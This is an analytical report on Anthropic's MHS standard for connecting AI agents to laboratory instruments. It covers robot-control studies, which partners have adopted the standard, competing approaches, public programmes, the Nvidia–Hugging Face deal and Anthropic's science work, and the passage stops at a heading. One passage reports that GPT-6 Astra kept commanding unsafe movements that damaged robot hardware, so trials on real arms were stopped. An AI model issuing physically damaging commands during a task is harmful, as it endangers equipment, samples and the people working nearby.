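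The researchers added a cursor to the gripper's camera image. The model could place it on any point to learn what object was there and how far away it was. This raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. Maps that showed the depth of the whole scene made little difference. The models seem to have struggled mainly to locate things precisely, since one exact distance helped them more than a map of approximate ones.

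The models did even better when they supervised a separate neural network trained to move the arm. But on familiar tasks the trained network worked best alone, because the models overruled it too often. On three new tasks that the network could not do at all, the best models had some success.

#### Tests on real arms

Results from July 2026 are already old in this field. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot, using six tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. Each model had at most 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit for finishing part of a task. The best models averaged 45% to 48%.

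Many failures came from small differences between the commands and what physically happened. The arms sagged under their own weight, and objects seemed to shift position between camera views. The bowls were particularly difficult because their walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. Stronger models checked by lifting, while weaker ones often relied on the reading and let go of bowls they had already grasped. Five models completed this task in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in at most 25%.

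Even the stronger models sometimes made mistakes they could not undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Nearly all of them failed a task that required standing bottles upright, partly because the bottles were at the edge of the arms' reach. Of 180 attempts, 6 ended with one bottle upright and none with two.

Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days. That trend is based on a few record-setting models over four months, and a score of 48% can double only once more. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also graded the videos. Still, over the same months the best rate of work rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost per step fell by a factor of 6.2, and grading probably doesn't explain either improvement.

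In two other studies, GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on the test conditions. According to Leet and colleagues, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that Astra beat all 40 published robot-control systems on a simulated benchmark. But the researchers stopped testing it on real arms after 33 trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. Jia and colleagues let Astra write programs as well as issue single commands, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real set-ups. However, a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

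A model that reasons well in general may still control a particular robot poorly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks. Without any robot training, Astra was competitive with trained systems on several of the benchmarks, but it fell far behind on one that uses a humanoid robot.

#### What this means for a laboratory bench

In most automated laboratories, the plate reader stays in one place and a fixed program moves the plate there, so the model only has to request the transfer, not steer a gripper. Weak spatial judgement matters more when something goes wrong, such as an arm dropping a plate. The robot tests also used solid objects, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would recognise a problem like Genentech's bubbles.

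The experiments show that how a model is connected to equipment can matter as much as the model itself. Berman and colleagues found that the same model could look weak or strong depending on how they connected it to the robot. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of GPT-6 Astra, lists five recent systems that each built their own interface and their own way of presenting what the robot sees. These differences make it hard to compare results or to reuse one group's work in another's system. MHS could reduce that duplication, but an interface that sends every command correctly may still leave out a distance reading that the model needs.

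### How far interoperability is the bottleneck

These studies cannot measure how many experiments never happen because a laboratory fails to connect its machines. Groups that fail at this step have nothing to publish, so the published record tends to understate the problem that MHS addresses.

The experiments do show some of the work needed to connect and operate laboratory equipment. Researchers at Liverpool built a mobile robot to link their instruments, people carried plates for Coscientist, and Ginkgo's engineers wrote every machine protocol for GPT-5. Óptima's droplet machine could run only one experiment at a time because its messages had no identifiers, so running several at once could have matched results to the wrong recipe. A good common interface would prevent that particular fault.

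Yet Óptima worked without a new standard. Its two physical platforms used different existing interfaces, and the agent wrote code for each one. Möller and colleagues say this let them add equipment without a dedicated protocol for agents.

Once the machines are connected, other delays limit the work. Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign lasted 128 hours, but the equipment was in use for only 34 of them. Nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware accounted for most of the rest. In materials science, researchers must still work out how to make a new material, however quickly they can connect a furnace. Bassen, Stiles and colleagues say in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) that discovery has lagged behind prediction because it is hard to design reactions that reliably make a new material.

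Interoperability therefore looks like the main bottleneck for a laboratory that wants to start having AI run its experiments, particularly one without engineers. It limits existing AI-run laboratories much less, and their harder problems are faulty measurements, physical handling and interpreting results.

MHS might help with some of those problems too, depending on what its drivers report. Óptima's flow reactor was described as accepting any light setting from 0 to 100%, but a more detailed description of the installed lamp listed only five levels. The agent read this and planned its experiments around those levels. On the droplet machine, a driver that also passed on the camera image would have given the agent a chance to notice that the light had moved.

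## Who is adopting the standard and who is building something else

How much an MHS driver reports depends on who writes it, and the manufacturer usually knows the instrument best. At launch, Anthropic named ten companies that make equipment or its software and have some plan for MHS. The plans range from a driver already in testing to little more than talks.

### What the launch partners have promised

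| Company | Product | Commitment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tecan | Fluent liquid handlers | Adding support |
| Automata | LINQ, a platform for automated laboratories | Adding support |
| MBF Bioscience | ScanImage, microscope software | Adding support |
| AWS | Strands Robots, a library that connects agents to robots | Adding support |
| Hugging Face | LeRobot, a robotics library | Adding support |
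| Raspberry Pi | Several products, after tests with a camera driver | Adding support |
| QIAGEN | QIAsymphony Connect, which extracts DNA and RNA | Working proof of concept |
| Doosan Robotics | Robotic arms | Testing |
| Universal Robots | Its robotics platform | Planning support after early access |
| Danaher | Instruments and automated laboratories | Exploring |

News reports have blurred these differences. TNW listed Danaher among the companies that "have been trying" MHS, but Anthropic says only that it and Danaher are exploring what MHS could do for Danaher's products. The distinction matters because Danaher is the largest instrument maker in the table. It owns Beckman Coulter, which makes liquid handlers, Molecular Devices, which makes plate readers, and the microscope maker Leica Microsystems. Danaher has not promised any support so far, but full support would bring MHS to much of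 the equipment in an ordinary biology laboratory.

Among established instrument makers, Tecan has made the firmest promise. It is adding support for the standard to its Fluent machines so that agents can find and operate them directly, but it has given no date. Until customers can buy machines with that support, the plan is weak evidence of adoption. Companies also planned to support LECIS, a 1998 standard that laboratories never widely adopted.

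Several of the others are software companies, which take a smaller risk. AWS would lose little if MHS failed, because its Strands Agents project presents MHS as an addition to Zenoh, which links robots on one local network, and AWS IoT Core, which links fleets across several sites. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its support is poor evidence of independent demand.

The AWS software may bring some machines onto MHS before their makers adopt the standard. Its examples use the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, and in the pre-release version any robot that a Strands agent drives can appear on an MHS network.

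QIAGEN's trial is narrower than the others. The company commercially launched QIAsymphony Connect on the same day as MHS, according to 1stOncology's *QIAGEN Launches QIAsymphony Connect for Automated Clinical Nucleic Acid Extraction* (2026). The machine is for clinical laboratories that test patient samples. In the proof of concept, agents help staff find the cause of a fault and guide an operator through the recovery. Limiting agents to this role is sensible when patient samples are involved, but it means the trial tests MHS more as a source of information than as a means of control.

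### What has shipped since August

By early December no partner appears to have released MHS support to ordinary customers. MBF Bioscience describes its driver as a feature in testing. ScanImage runs microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories, but the interface works through vDAQ, MBF's own data-acquisition hardware, so laboratories using other hardware may have to wait longer. Tecan, Hugging Face and Raspberry Pi do not seem to have announced a release. Partners may well still be working in private, since they have little reason to ship a product before the specification is final.

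Automata has described the most complete use of MHS by a supplier. In a post from the day after the launch, Automata (2026) recounts a run in which a robotic arm reaches for a rack of tubes that is not there. Most scheduling programs would stop and wait for a person, but LINQ calls Claude through MHS. Cameras on the bench confirm that the rack is missing, and the system locates it in the centrifuge. Claude proposes picking up the rack, placing it on the scanner and repeating the scan. LINQ assesses the proposal, replans the run and has the arm carry it out, then checks the camera again before clearing the error.

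In this design, LINQ runs the ordinary schedule, and Claude takes part only after something has gone wrong. Claude's slowness hardly matters then, because the alternative is to wait for a person, perhaps until morning.

Automata says that roughly 80% of errors involving its robotic arm come from misplaced labware. That figure covers only arm errors, so if they caused a quarter of a laboratory's stoppages, recovering every misplaced item would prevent about a fifth of all stoppages. Automata has not published how often the recovery works or how often LINQ rejects Claude's proposals. For other faults, such as a wrongly arranged liquid-handling deck or a room too hot for the incubator, the system can identify the cause, but a person has to fix it.

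Adding MHS to a platform like LINQ is quicker than adding it to every instrument, because one connection covers everything the platform already controls. But the laboratory still depends on the platform's maker. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Forlini that scientific equipment "suffers from proprietary solutions that are very brittle". Adding MHS at the platform level can leave those solutions in place beneath it.

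### Large instrument makers missing from the list

Anthropic did not name Thermo Fisher Scientific, Agilent, Hamilton, ZEISS or Opentrons as partners. ZEISS recommends the older standards SiLA 2 and LADS, and Opentrons sells lower-priced liquid handlers.

Some of these companies have a business to protect. Thermo Fisher has sold a scheduling program called Momentum since 2009, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that Momentum has drivers for more than 500 types of instrument. If instruments came with a shared interface, a new competitor could offer similar coverage without writing 500 drivers. Thermo Fisher also makes the robots that carry plates between instruments. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Advanced lab automation robots for microplate handling and workflow integration* describes one that serves instruments on all sides and supports up to 360 plates for unattended runs.

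Hamilton sells some of the work that MHS is meant to eliminate. In its brochure, Hamilton offers engineers who design everything from custom racks to complex system integrations. In July 2025 it also bought technology from the British company UK Robotics and made that technology the basis of its own scheduling software.

None of this shows that the absent companies oppose MHS. Thermo Fisher, Hamilton and Opentrons do not seem to have commented on it publicly, and any of them could be in the preview without an announcement. Thermo Fisher does have other AI partners, having agreed to work with OpenAI in October 2025 and with Nvidia on automated laboratories in January 2026.

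Laboratories can also connect these machines without the maker's help. The open-source library PyLabRobot already commands Hamilton liquid handlers, so someone could wrap it in an MHS driver. One driver for Momentum might let an agent request work from hundreds of instrument types. But Hamilton would not have checked the safety limits in a driver that a customer wrote.

### What competitors are trying to own

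Most companies in this field do not treat the interface as their product. They want to own something that it connects.

| Approach | Examples | Equipment within reach | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the laboratory | Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences, Google DeepMind, Ginkgo | Whatever the company buys and connects | Money and space |
| Supply robot models, simulation or chips | Nvidia, Google's Gemini Robotics | In principle, anything a person can operate by hand | Reliability of the robot |
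| Sell robots or remote access | Opentrons, Medra, Emerald Cloud Lab | The supplier's machines or site, or instruments its robots can work | Dependence on one supplier |
| Set a shared interface | Anthropic, SiLA | Devices that other software can command | Manufacturers' cooperation |

#### Companies with their own laboratories

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025, an unusually large first round. Its founders are Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the disputed A-Lab paper. The company is building laboratories where robots make and test materials, with better superconductors as an early goal. It wants to train its AI models on the results, including those from failed experiments, which journals rarely publish.

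Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had raised $550 million by October 2025 for automated laboratories that cover biology, chemistry and materials. Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK during 2026 and design it from the start to work with its Gemini models.

Like any laboratory, each of these companies has to connect its instruments, but it can pay engineers to do so once and keep the result. Each company also controls how its laboratory measures things, which is valuable because A-Lab and the Óptima droplet machine both had measurement problems after the machines were connected. None of this makes it easier for scientists elsewhere to access an instrument.

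Companies that see their private connections as an advantage have little reason to publish their drivers. But they would benefit from buying instruments that arrive ready to connect, so they might use MHS without promoting it.

Ginkgo runs a laboratory and sells the equipment for one. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, gave it a contract worth about $47 million for a system with 97 instruments and the carts, robotic arms and track that link them. MHS does not include the linking hardware. It can signal an arm that a plate is ready, but the laboratory still has to buy the arm and put it within reach of the two machines it moves plates between.

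#### Robot models, simulation and chips

Nvidia supplies most of what a company needs to develop a robot. Its Isaac GR00T models turn camera images and an instruction into movements, its Cosmos models generate simulated physical scenes for training, and its Jetson computers run AI on the robot itself. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that Nvidia would release future GR00T and Cosmos models under a permissive licence, which lets developers modify and deploy them.

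Nvidia can afford to give models away because they create demand for its chips. *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* (Demaitre, 2026) attributes the company's support for open-source software in general to the same strategy. Anthropic's position is similar in that a free standard for instruments would give laboratories more reasons to pay for an AI model, although they could choose a competitor's.

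Google began releasing its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. One kind controls a robot's movements directly, while another reasons about space and plans the steps of a task. Google has worked with the robot makers Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Investors are also putting large sums into robots. TNW reports that NEURA Robotics in Germany raised up to $1.4 billion in 2026, more than Periodic Labs and Lila had raised between them by October 2025.

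A sufficiently capable robot could operate machines that MHS can't reach, such as an old incubator, by turning the dial and reading the display. For an instrument that already accepts commands, this would be slower and more fragile than sending a network message, which can set a temperature almost instantly with no risk of knocking over a bottle. In the October tests on a real two-armed robot, even the best general-purpose models earned less than half the available credit.

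The two approaches can work in the same laboratory. MHS treats a robotic arm like any other device, so an agent could request a transfer through MHS while a GR00T model computes how to move the arm.

#### Laboratory robots and remote laboratories

Opentrons lists its OT-2 liquid handler from $15,950 and its larger Flex from $24,950, according to IntuitionLabs. Both accept Python programs, so a laboratory could probably write an MHS driver for them without the company's involvement. A reusable driver would make the most difference at these prices, because several weeks of specialist integration could cost more than the machine.

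Medra, a San Francisco company that raised $52 million in December 2025, uses robotic arms and cameras to operate standard laboratory instruments. The robot can use the same buttons and doors as a technician, so it works even when an instrument's software is closed. The customer depends on Medra to keep the robot working, rather than on the instrument maker to open its interface.

A remote laboratory runs experiments for its customers, so they don't have to connect any instruments. Emerald Cloud Lab customers write commands that describe an experiment, and the company carries it out on its own equipment. Carnegie Mellon has built a university version. Its entry in ARPA-H's *IGoR Teaming Profiles* describes more than 80 major instruments, in a 15,000-square-foot laboratory for biology and chemistry and a 2,300-square-foot one for metals. Remote users need only one interface, to the laboratory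 as a whole, but they have to ship samples there and use the methods it offers. The operator still has to connect every instrument, so MHS could be useful to a company like Emerald even if its customers didn't notice.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has so far worked mainly in other organisations' laboratories. GPT-5 designed plates for Ginkgo's machines, and a group at MIT connected a later model to the group's quantum equipment. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021 and began to rebuild one in 2024. It does not appear to have announced a laboratory of its own or a standard for instruments. Its models can use whatever interface a partner provides, which could include MHS if the standard is model-agnostic, as Anthropic says it is.

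### Public programmes

Governments pay for many laboratory instruments and could make an open interface a condition of their grants. Seven drug-industry and research organisations have said they will require one for the instruments they buy, but none of the main public programmes in this field seems to have done so yet.

#### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy runs it and wants to combine AI with the supercomputers, data and instruments of its national laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Periodic Labs were among 24 organisations that signed cooperation agreements with the department the following month. Joining the mission therefore does not commit a company to one way of connecting instruments.

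One of its projects, led by Carnegie Mellon with Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, addresses nearly the same problem as MHS by a different route. Carnegie Mellon's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* explains that AI agents will write the instructions for each laboratory's own robots and instruments. The agents will practise in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory, and correct their programs there before anyone runs them on real machines. The laboratories will also share the resulting skills. For example, agents at one site could adapt another site's program for loading a centrifuge to a different centrifuge and a different room.

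MHS provides a common form for describing devices, while this project uses agents to handle the differences between laboratories. An agent that writes code for an unfamiliar instrument still needs an accurate description of it, and an MHS reference file could supply one. Carnegie Mellon is well placed to combine the two because it is also an MHS partner, although its announcement of the project does not mention the standard.

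Agents can also use digital twins to rehearse, which could reveal that an arm would hit an open drawer. Rehearsal will not reveal problems that nobody has modelled, which could include foam like Genentech's.

The project is in Phase I, which is meant to identify approaches that deserve more funding. It will first demonstrate increasingly complex tasks at Carnegie Mellon, then run tests at the two national laboratories. The department set Phase I awards at $500,000 to $750,000, which is small compared with private funding for automated laboratories.

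PNNL, another Department of Energy laboratory, has a related project. Its *Automated Chemical Experiment Design* presents AutoLabs, which uses several AI agents to turn the requirements of a chemical experiment into specifications that robotic hardware can use. This happens before a device receives a command, so a laboratory with perfect drivers could still need something like AutoLabs to decide which commands to send.

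#### ARPA-H's IGoR

ARPA-H, a US agency that funds high-risk health research, is recruiting teams for a programme called the Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR). It has four parts:

- detailed models of diseases
- a "science engine" in which AI directs the research
- experimental procedures that work in more than one laboratory
- a marketplace where researchers can find a laboratory to run an experiment

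The third part deals with interoperability at a higher level than MHS does. Two laboratories whose liquid handlers both have MHS drivers could still get different results if they mix for different times or store a reagent differently. IGoR's procedures are meant to be precise enough to prevent this. Its marketplace would then need a way to turn a shared procedure into commands for each laboratory's machines, and MHS is one candidate.

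Prospective applicants' public profiles give some idea of what they think is missing. Aeris, a small company in Colorado, offers to translate scientists' intentions into machine-readable formats and is looking for laboratories that can show reproducible results across sites. Cellanome, which makes a machine for studying individual cells, instead proposes procedures locked to its own instrument, which would make results easier to reproduce, but only for laboratories that buy it. ARPA-H does not evaluate or endorse the profiles, so they are evidence of interest and not of funded work.

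#### The UK, the EU and China

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave 12 projects roughly £500,000 each over nine months to develop AI systems that plan and run experiments. Lila and the University of Liverpool are among the recipients. Funding several competing designs at once is a reasonable way to find out what works, but it does not produce a common interface.

The European Union opened a €107 million pilot of RAISE, its Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. RAISE brings together computing power, data and researchers, and has less to do with laboratory equipment. Europe's main contributions to interoperability are still SiLA 2 and LADS.

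China's State Council put science first among the areas in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Chinese researchers already had considerable experience with automated laboratories. In 2023 a robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China analysed Martian meteorites and used them to make a catalyst that produces oxygen from water.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories are unlikely to help shape MHS during the preview. Once the specification is open source, they could use it with Chinese models. Chinese instrument makers might also adopt it to sell abroad, but a standard that an American AI company controls would be a risky choice for their home market.

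### Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, where developers share open AI models and data, is adding MHS to LeRobot, its open-source library for training and running robots. But a robotic duck that Hugging Face introduced on the day of the MHS launch does not use the standard, Anthropic told Forlini.

The same day, Forlini also reported that Nvidia was set to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion. The agreement became public a week later, on 3 September, when Nvidia gave the exact price as $12,930,300,000. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not wanted a single dominant investor.

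The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Fortune (2026) concludes that Nvidia values the company mainly for its central position in open-source AI, where it has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Nvidia's push beyond chips into the software and tools that developers use.

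Nvidia expects to complete its $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department was already investigating other Nvidia conduct, including its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips.

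For MHS, the deal matters mainly because of LeRobot. In July, Hugging Face and Nvidia added GR00T 1.7 and Isaac Teleop, Nvidia's framework for controlling robots remotely, to the library. If Hugging Face finishes its MHS work, LeRobot will offer developers both Nvidia's robot models and Anthropic's device standard. The models and the standard do different jobs, and Nvidia would have good reasons to support both. Agents that can use more equipment need more computing power, much of which comes from Nvidia chips. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

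Nvidia could still neglect MHS without removing it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers will keep their choice of models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms, and that Hugging Face will not require Nvidia hardware. These promises do not specifically cover device standards. Nvidia could give its Isaac tools better documentation and faster fixes while the MHS code gradually stopped working with new robots.

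Other developers could limit the damage, because LeRobot's licence lets anyone copy the library and maintain their own version. MHS drivers are also ordinary software that laboratories can publish on any code-sharing site. The Justice Department's concern about distribution therefore applies less to MHS than to the large AI models that Hugging Face hosts. Most of the instrument makers and laboratories in the preview do not depend on LeRobot, so the sale would matter more for MHS if small robots became its main use.

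### Whether competitors support MHS

OpenAI, Google, Periodic Labs and Lila do not appear to have endorsed MHS or proposed a competing standard for describing instruments to AI agents. Amazon comes closest to an exception because it develops its own AI models and is adding MHS support, but as an investor in Anthropic it has an interest in the outcome.

Competitors have some reason to hold off on adopting the standard, since Anthropic controls the specification for now and has not said who will decide on changes after it becomes open source. Instrument makers might worry about this less than OpenAI would, because they do not sell rival models.

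The history of MCP suggests that such rivalry need not last. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, four months after its release, and Google followed in April, while Anthropic still controlled the protocol. But Anthropic had published MCP's specification and code at launch, so competitors could study and build on them without permission. They would have to apply to Anthropic for access to MHS.

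## What Anthropic's statements and actions show about its aims

An instrument maker or rival AI company that builds on MHS has to guess how Anthropic will behave once others depend on the standard. The things Anthropic has built, paid for and given away are better evidence than its lengthy explanations of its aims, because any company would give attractive reasons for a launch. This is especially true of what it did before it had MHS to promote.

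### From research software to laboratory instruments

Anthropic's science programme started with software. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a set of data connections, ready-made instructions and support for biologists and drug companies. Anthropic called faster scientific progress a core part of its public benefit mission and said it eventually wanted AI models to make discoveries autonomously. The product was more limited. Claude could search the medical literature, look up records in a laboratory's electronic notebook, check the quality of gene-sequencing data and draft a protocol, but a person still had to carry the protocol out.

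Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, which tests knowledge of laboratory procedures, compared with 0.79 for people. A model can do well on such a test and still run a procedure badly, as Genentech's foaming samples later showed.

In February 2026, Anthropic named the Allen Institute and HHMI as founding partners in life sciences (Anthropic, 2026). The Allen Institute planned to use teams of specialised agents to combine different kinds of biological data and help design experiments. HHMI was to develop agents at Janelia for use in laboratories and integrate them with scientific instruments. Anthropic had therefore publicly committed to connecting Claude to laboratory equipment almost seven months before it announced MHS.

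Cool said Anthropic chose these two institutes because they already help shape science. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) gives the example of the Allen Institute's maps of the mouse brain, which researchers in many fields use as standard tools. Such partners would suit Anthropic whether it wants good scientific results, wants other laboratories to copy its methods, or both.

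By late June, according to Buntz, Anthropic was describing a future in which Claude runs scientific workflows instead of only helping to plan them. Its main product for this is Claude Science, a workspace where Claude analyses data, queries scientific databases and operates specialised software. MHS would extend this work to scientific instruments.

Anthropic announced two offers for researchers alongside MHS. It opened 10,000 seats on a Claude team plan to verified scientists at universities and non-profits. Standard seats are free for a year, and premium seats cost $15 a month. It also extended its AI for Science programme well beyond biology. The programme gives up to $50,000 in Claude credits per project.

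These offers help scientists but cost Anthropic little. If it gave the maximum to 1,000 projects, the credits would have a face value of $50 million, or about 0.3% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for the third quarter of 2026. A free year also introduces scientists to a product they may later pay for.

Anthropic may also have bought expertise by acquiring the startup Coefficient Bio. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* cites one person with knowledge of the deal, and TechCrunch found its own sources. Anthropic had not answered a request for confirmation when Fierce Biotech published *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*, but the purchase probably happened. Coefficient had fewer than ten people, nearly all of them former Genentech computational biologists,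 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. The acquisition would strengthen Anthropic's work on drug design more than its work on equipment, and the company does not appear to have announced a laboratory of its own.

### The protein-design study

Nine days before the MHS launch, Anthropic published its best-documented laboratory result. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target like this.

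The researchers gave Claude a long prompt, a collection of papers, internet access and time on powerful processors. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran publicly available protein-design models, refined the results and selected 30 designs per target in each set-up. People approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no further scientific advice. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

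Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude had at least one success against 14 of the 15 targets. The share of designs that bound depended on the model and the set-up.

| Model and set-up | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a separate 24-hour session for each target | 35.1% |
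| Typical campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

The estimate for a typical campaign comes from a public database that pools designs by many people against many targets. Claude's hit rate ranged from zero on one target to 90% on another, so an easier mix of targets could account for part of its lead. The two Mythos Preview set-ups also differed in computing time. Separate sessions allowed up to 2,500 processor hours per target, while the combined session had 12,500 hours to divide among all the targets, or fewer than 1,000 each. The extra computing may have contributed to the gap between the set-ups as much as the narrower focus did.

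A comparison on a single target avoids the first of these problems. Adaptyv Bio had run a design competition for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, versus 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design beat the winner. With only 30 designs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%, still far above the entrants' rate.

None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein were confirmed to bind. The protein has a smooth surface that gives a binder little to hold. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups have struggled with, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

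The study is good evidence that Claude can run a design campaign that would normally take a specialist weeks. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude added to the design models it used, because nobody ran those models with a simple fixed program and the same amount of computing. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the hit rates and how tightly the proteins bind. A tight binder is only an early step towards a drug, and minibinders are not yet a standard type of medicine.

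The campaign did not use MHS. Claude finished designing the proteins within two days. People then ordered them and waited for outside laboratories to make and test them, which Anthropic says still takes weeks.

### Whether MHS is a "first move into physical AI"

Anthropic had staff programming robots a year before MHS, which Forlini called the company's first foray into physical AI. In August 2025 it ran an experiment in a warehouse to find out how much Claude helps people new to robotics. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company randomly divided eight employees into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team had a day to get its four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball.

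In the first of three phases, the teams drove the robot with its handheld controller. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer it. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude got its robot to find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

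Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed incorrect advice online, abandoned the easiest method of connecting and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But once connected, that team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude. The team with Claude produced about nine times as much code, some for side projects.

Each condition had only one team, so random assignment could not balance differences in skill, and the exact speed-up means little. Anthropic also acknowledges that all the participants normally used Claude every day, and that taking it away from half of them probably widened the gap.

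During the experiment, a person also caused the kind of accident that people worry AI could cause in laboratories. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. A speed limit in a driver would not have helped, because the robot was told to walk too far at a reasonable speed.

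In June 2026 the company tried again without the human teams. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same programming tasks. It finished them far faster than either team had, with a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands. The model still could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in the models rather than a concerted effort on robotics.

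Anthropic had also published *Claude plays robotics*, its study of simulated robots, before MHS, so "first move" is wrong as a description of its research. The phrase is fairer for what the company offers to others, because MHS is meant for other companies' equipment, while Project Fetch tested models and gave outsiders nothing to install.

Project Fetch also helps explain why Anthropic wanted a hardware standard. Its staff concluded in 2025 that simply connecting to a device and understanding it was surprisingly difficult, for people and for AI. Opus 4.7 later did both in minutes without MHS, but the robot was an off-the-shelf product with several working ways to connect and plenty of information online. A model would probably have far less information and fewer ways to connect when using an instrument that few people own and whose manual isn't online.

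### What the history of MCP suggests

MCP is the best guide to how Anthropic treats a successful standard. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within about five months of its release in November 2024, and a year after the release Microsoft Copilot also supported it. Anthropic reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the official kits for two programming languages. This is not the number of users, because a single project's automated systems can download the same kit many times a day.

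In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and AWS supported the fund. Giving OpenAI, a competitor, a founding role in it was a real concession. Day-to-day control changed less. Anthropic said the project's governance model would stay the same and its maintainers would continue their work.

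Two of the conditions that helped MCP also apply to MHS. One adapter can serve every AI model, and every AI company benefits when its models can use more tools, even through a competitor's standard. OpenAI had that incentive with MCP and would have it again with laboratory equipment.

#### Device makers' incentives

A software company can reach AI users at little cost by adding an MCP server. But instrument makers such as Hamilton and Thermo Fisher have more to lose from a standard than the typical MCP adopter did, because they have integration or software businesses to protect.

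AI may weaken instrument makers' position anyway. In a second experiment in its August study, Anthropic gave Claude a raw file from a chemical analyser, in an undocumented format that only the maker's software is meant to read. Claude worked out the encoding and checked its work by reproducing the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664 scans. It then calculated the sample's purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The test covered only one sample from one laboratory, but it suggests that secret file formats protect makers' software less well than they used to.

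Reading the files an instrument produces is easier than controlling the instrument. Laboratories lose only a few minutes if they guess a file format wrong, but a wrong motor command can break the instrument. To control it, they still need the maker's cooperation or a documented interface.

#### Slow replacement and physical risk

MCP spread through software updates, which can reach millions of computers in a week. MHS can spread that way only to devices that already accept commands from other software. Laboratories with other devices will have to buy new or modified machines to use it.

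Kemeny told Forlini that scientists will one day buy devices that work with AI out of the box, and added, "That's just the process of adopting a standard." The history of laboratory standards does not support that confidence. LECIS had the backing of a standards body and a national laboratory, but adoption stopped after a few companies.

Mistakes with hardware are also harder to undo. An MCP tool can do serious damage, for instance by deleting records, but a company with backups can often restore them, while a spilled patient sample can't be recovered. A careful manufacturer will therefore want to test an MHS driver on every model of machine it sells and decide who is responsible if an agent misuses it. Few publishers of calendar MCP servers had to do anything similar.

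These differences make it unlikely that MHS will spread as fast as MCP did, even if Anthropic manages it equally well. They are less relevant to whether Anthropic will eventually give up control of MHS. Anthropic handed over MCP about a year after release, when competitors already relied on it, and has not promised to do the same with MHS.

### What Anthropic told investors

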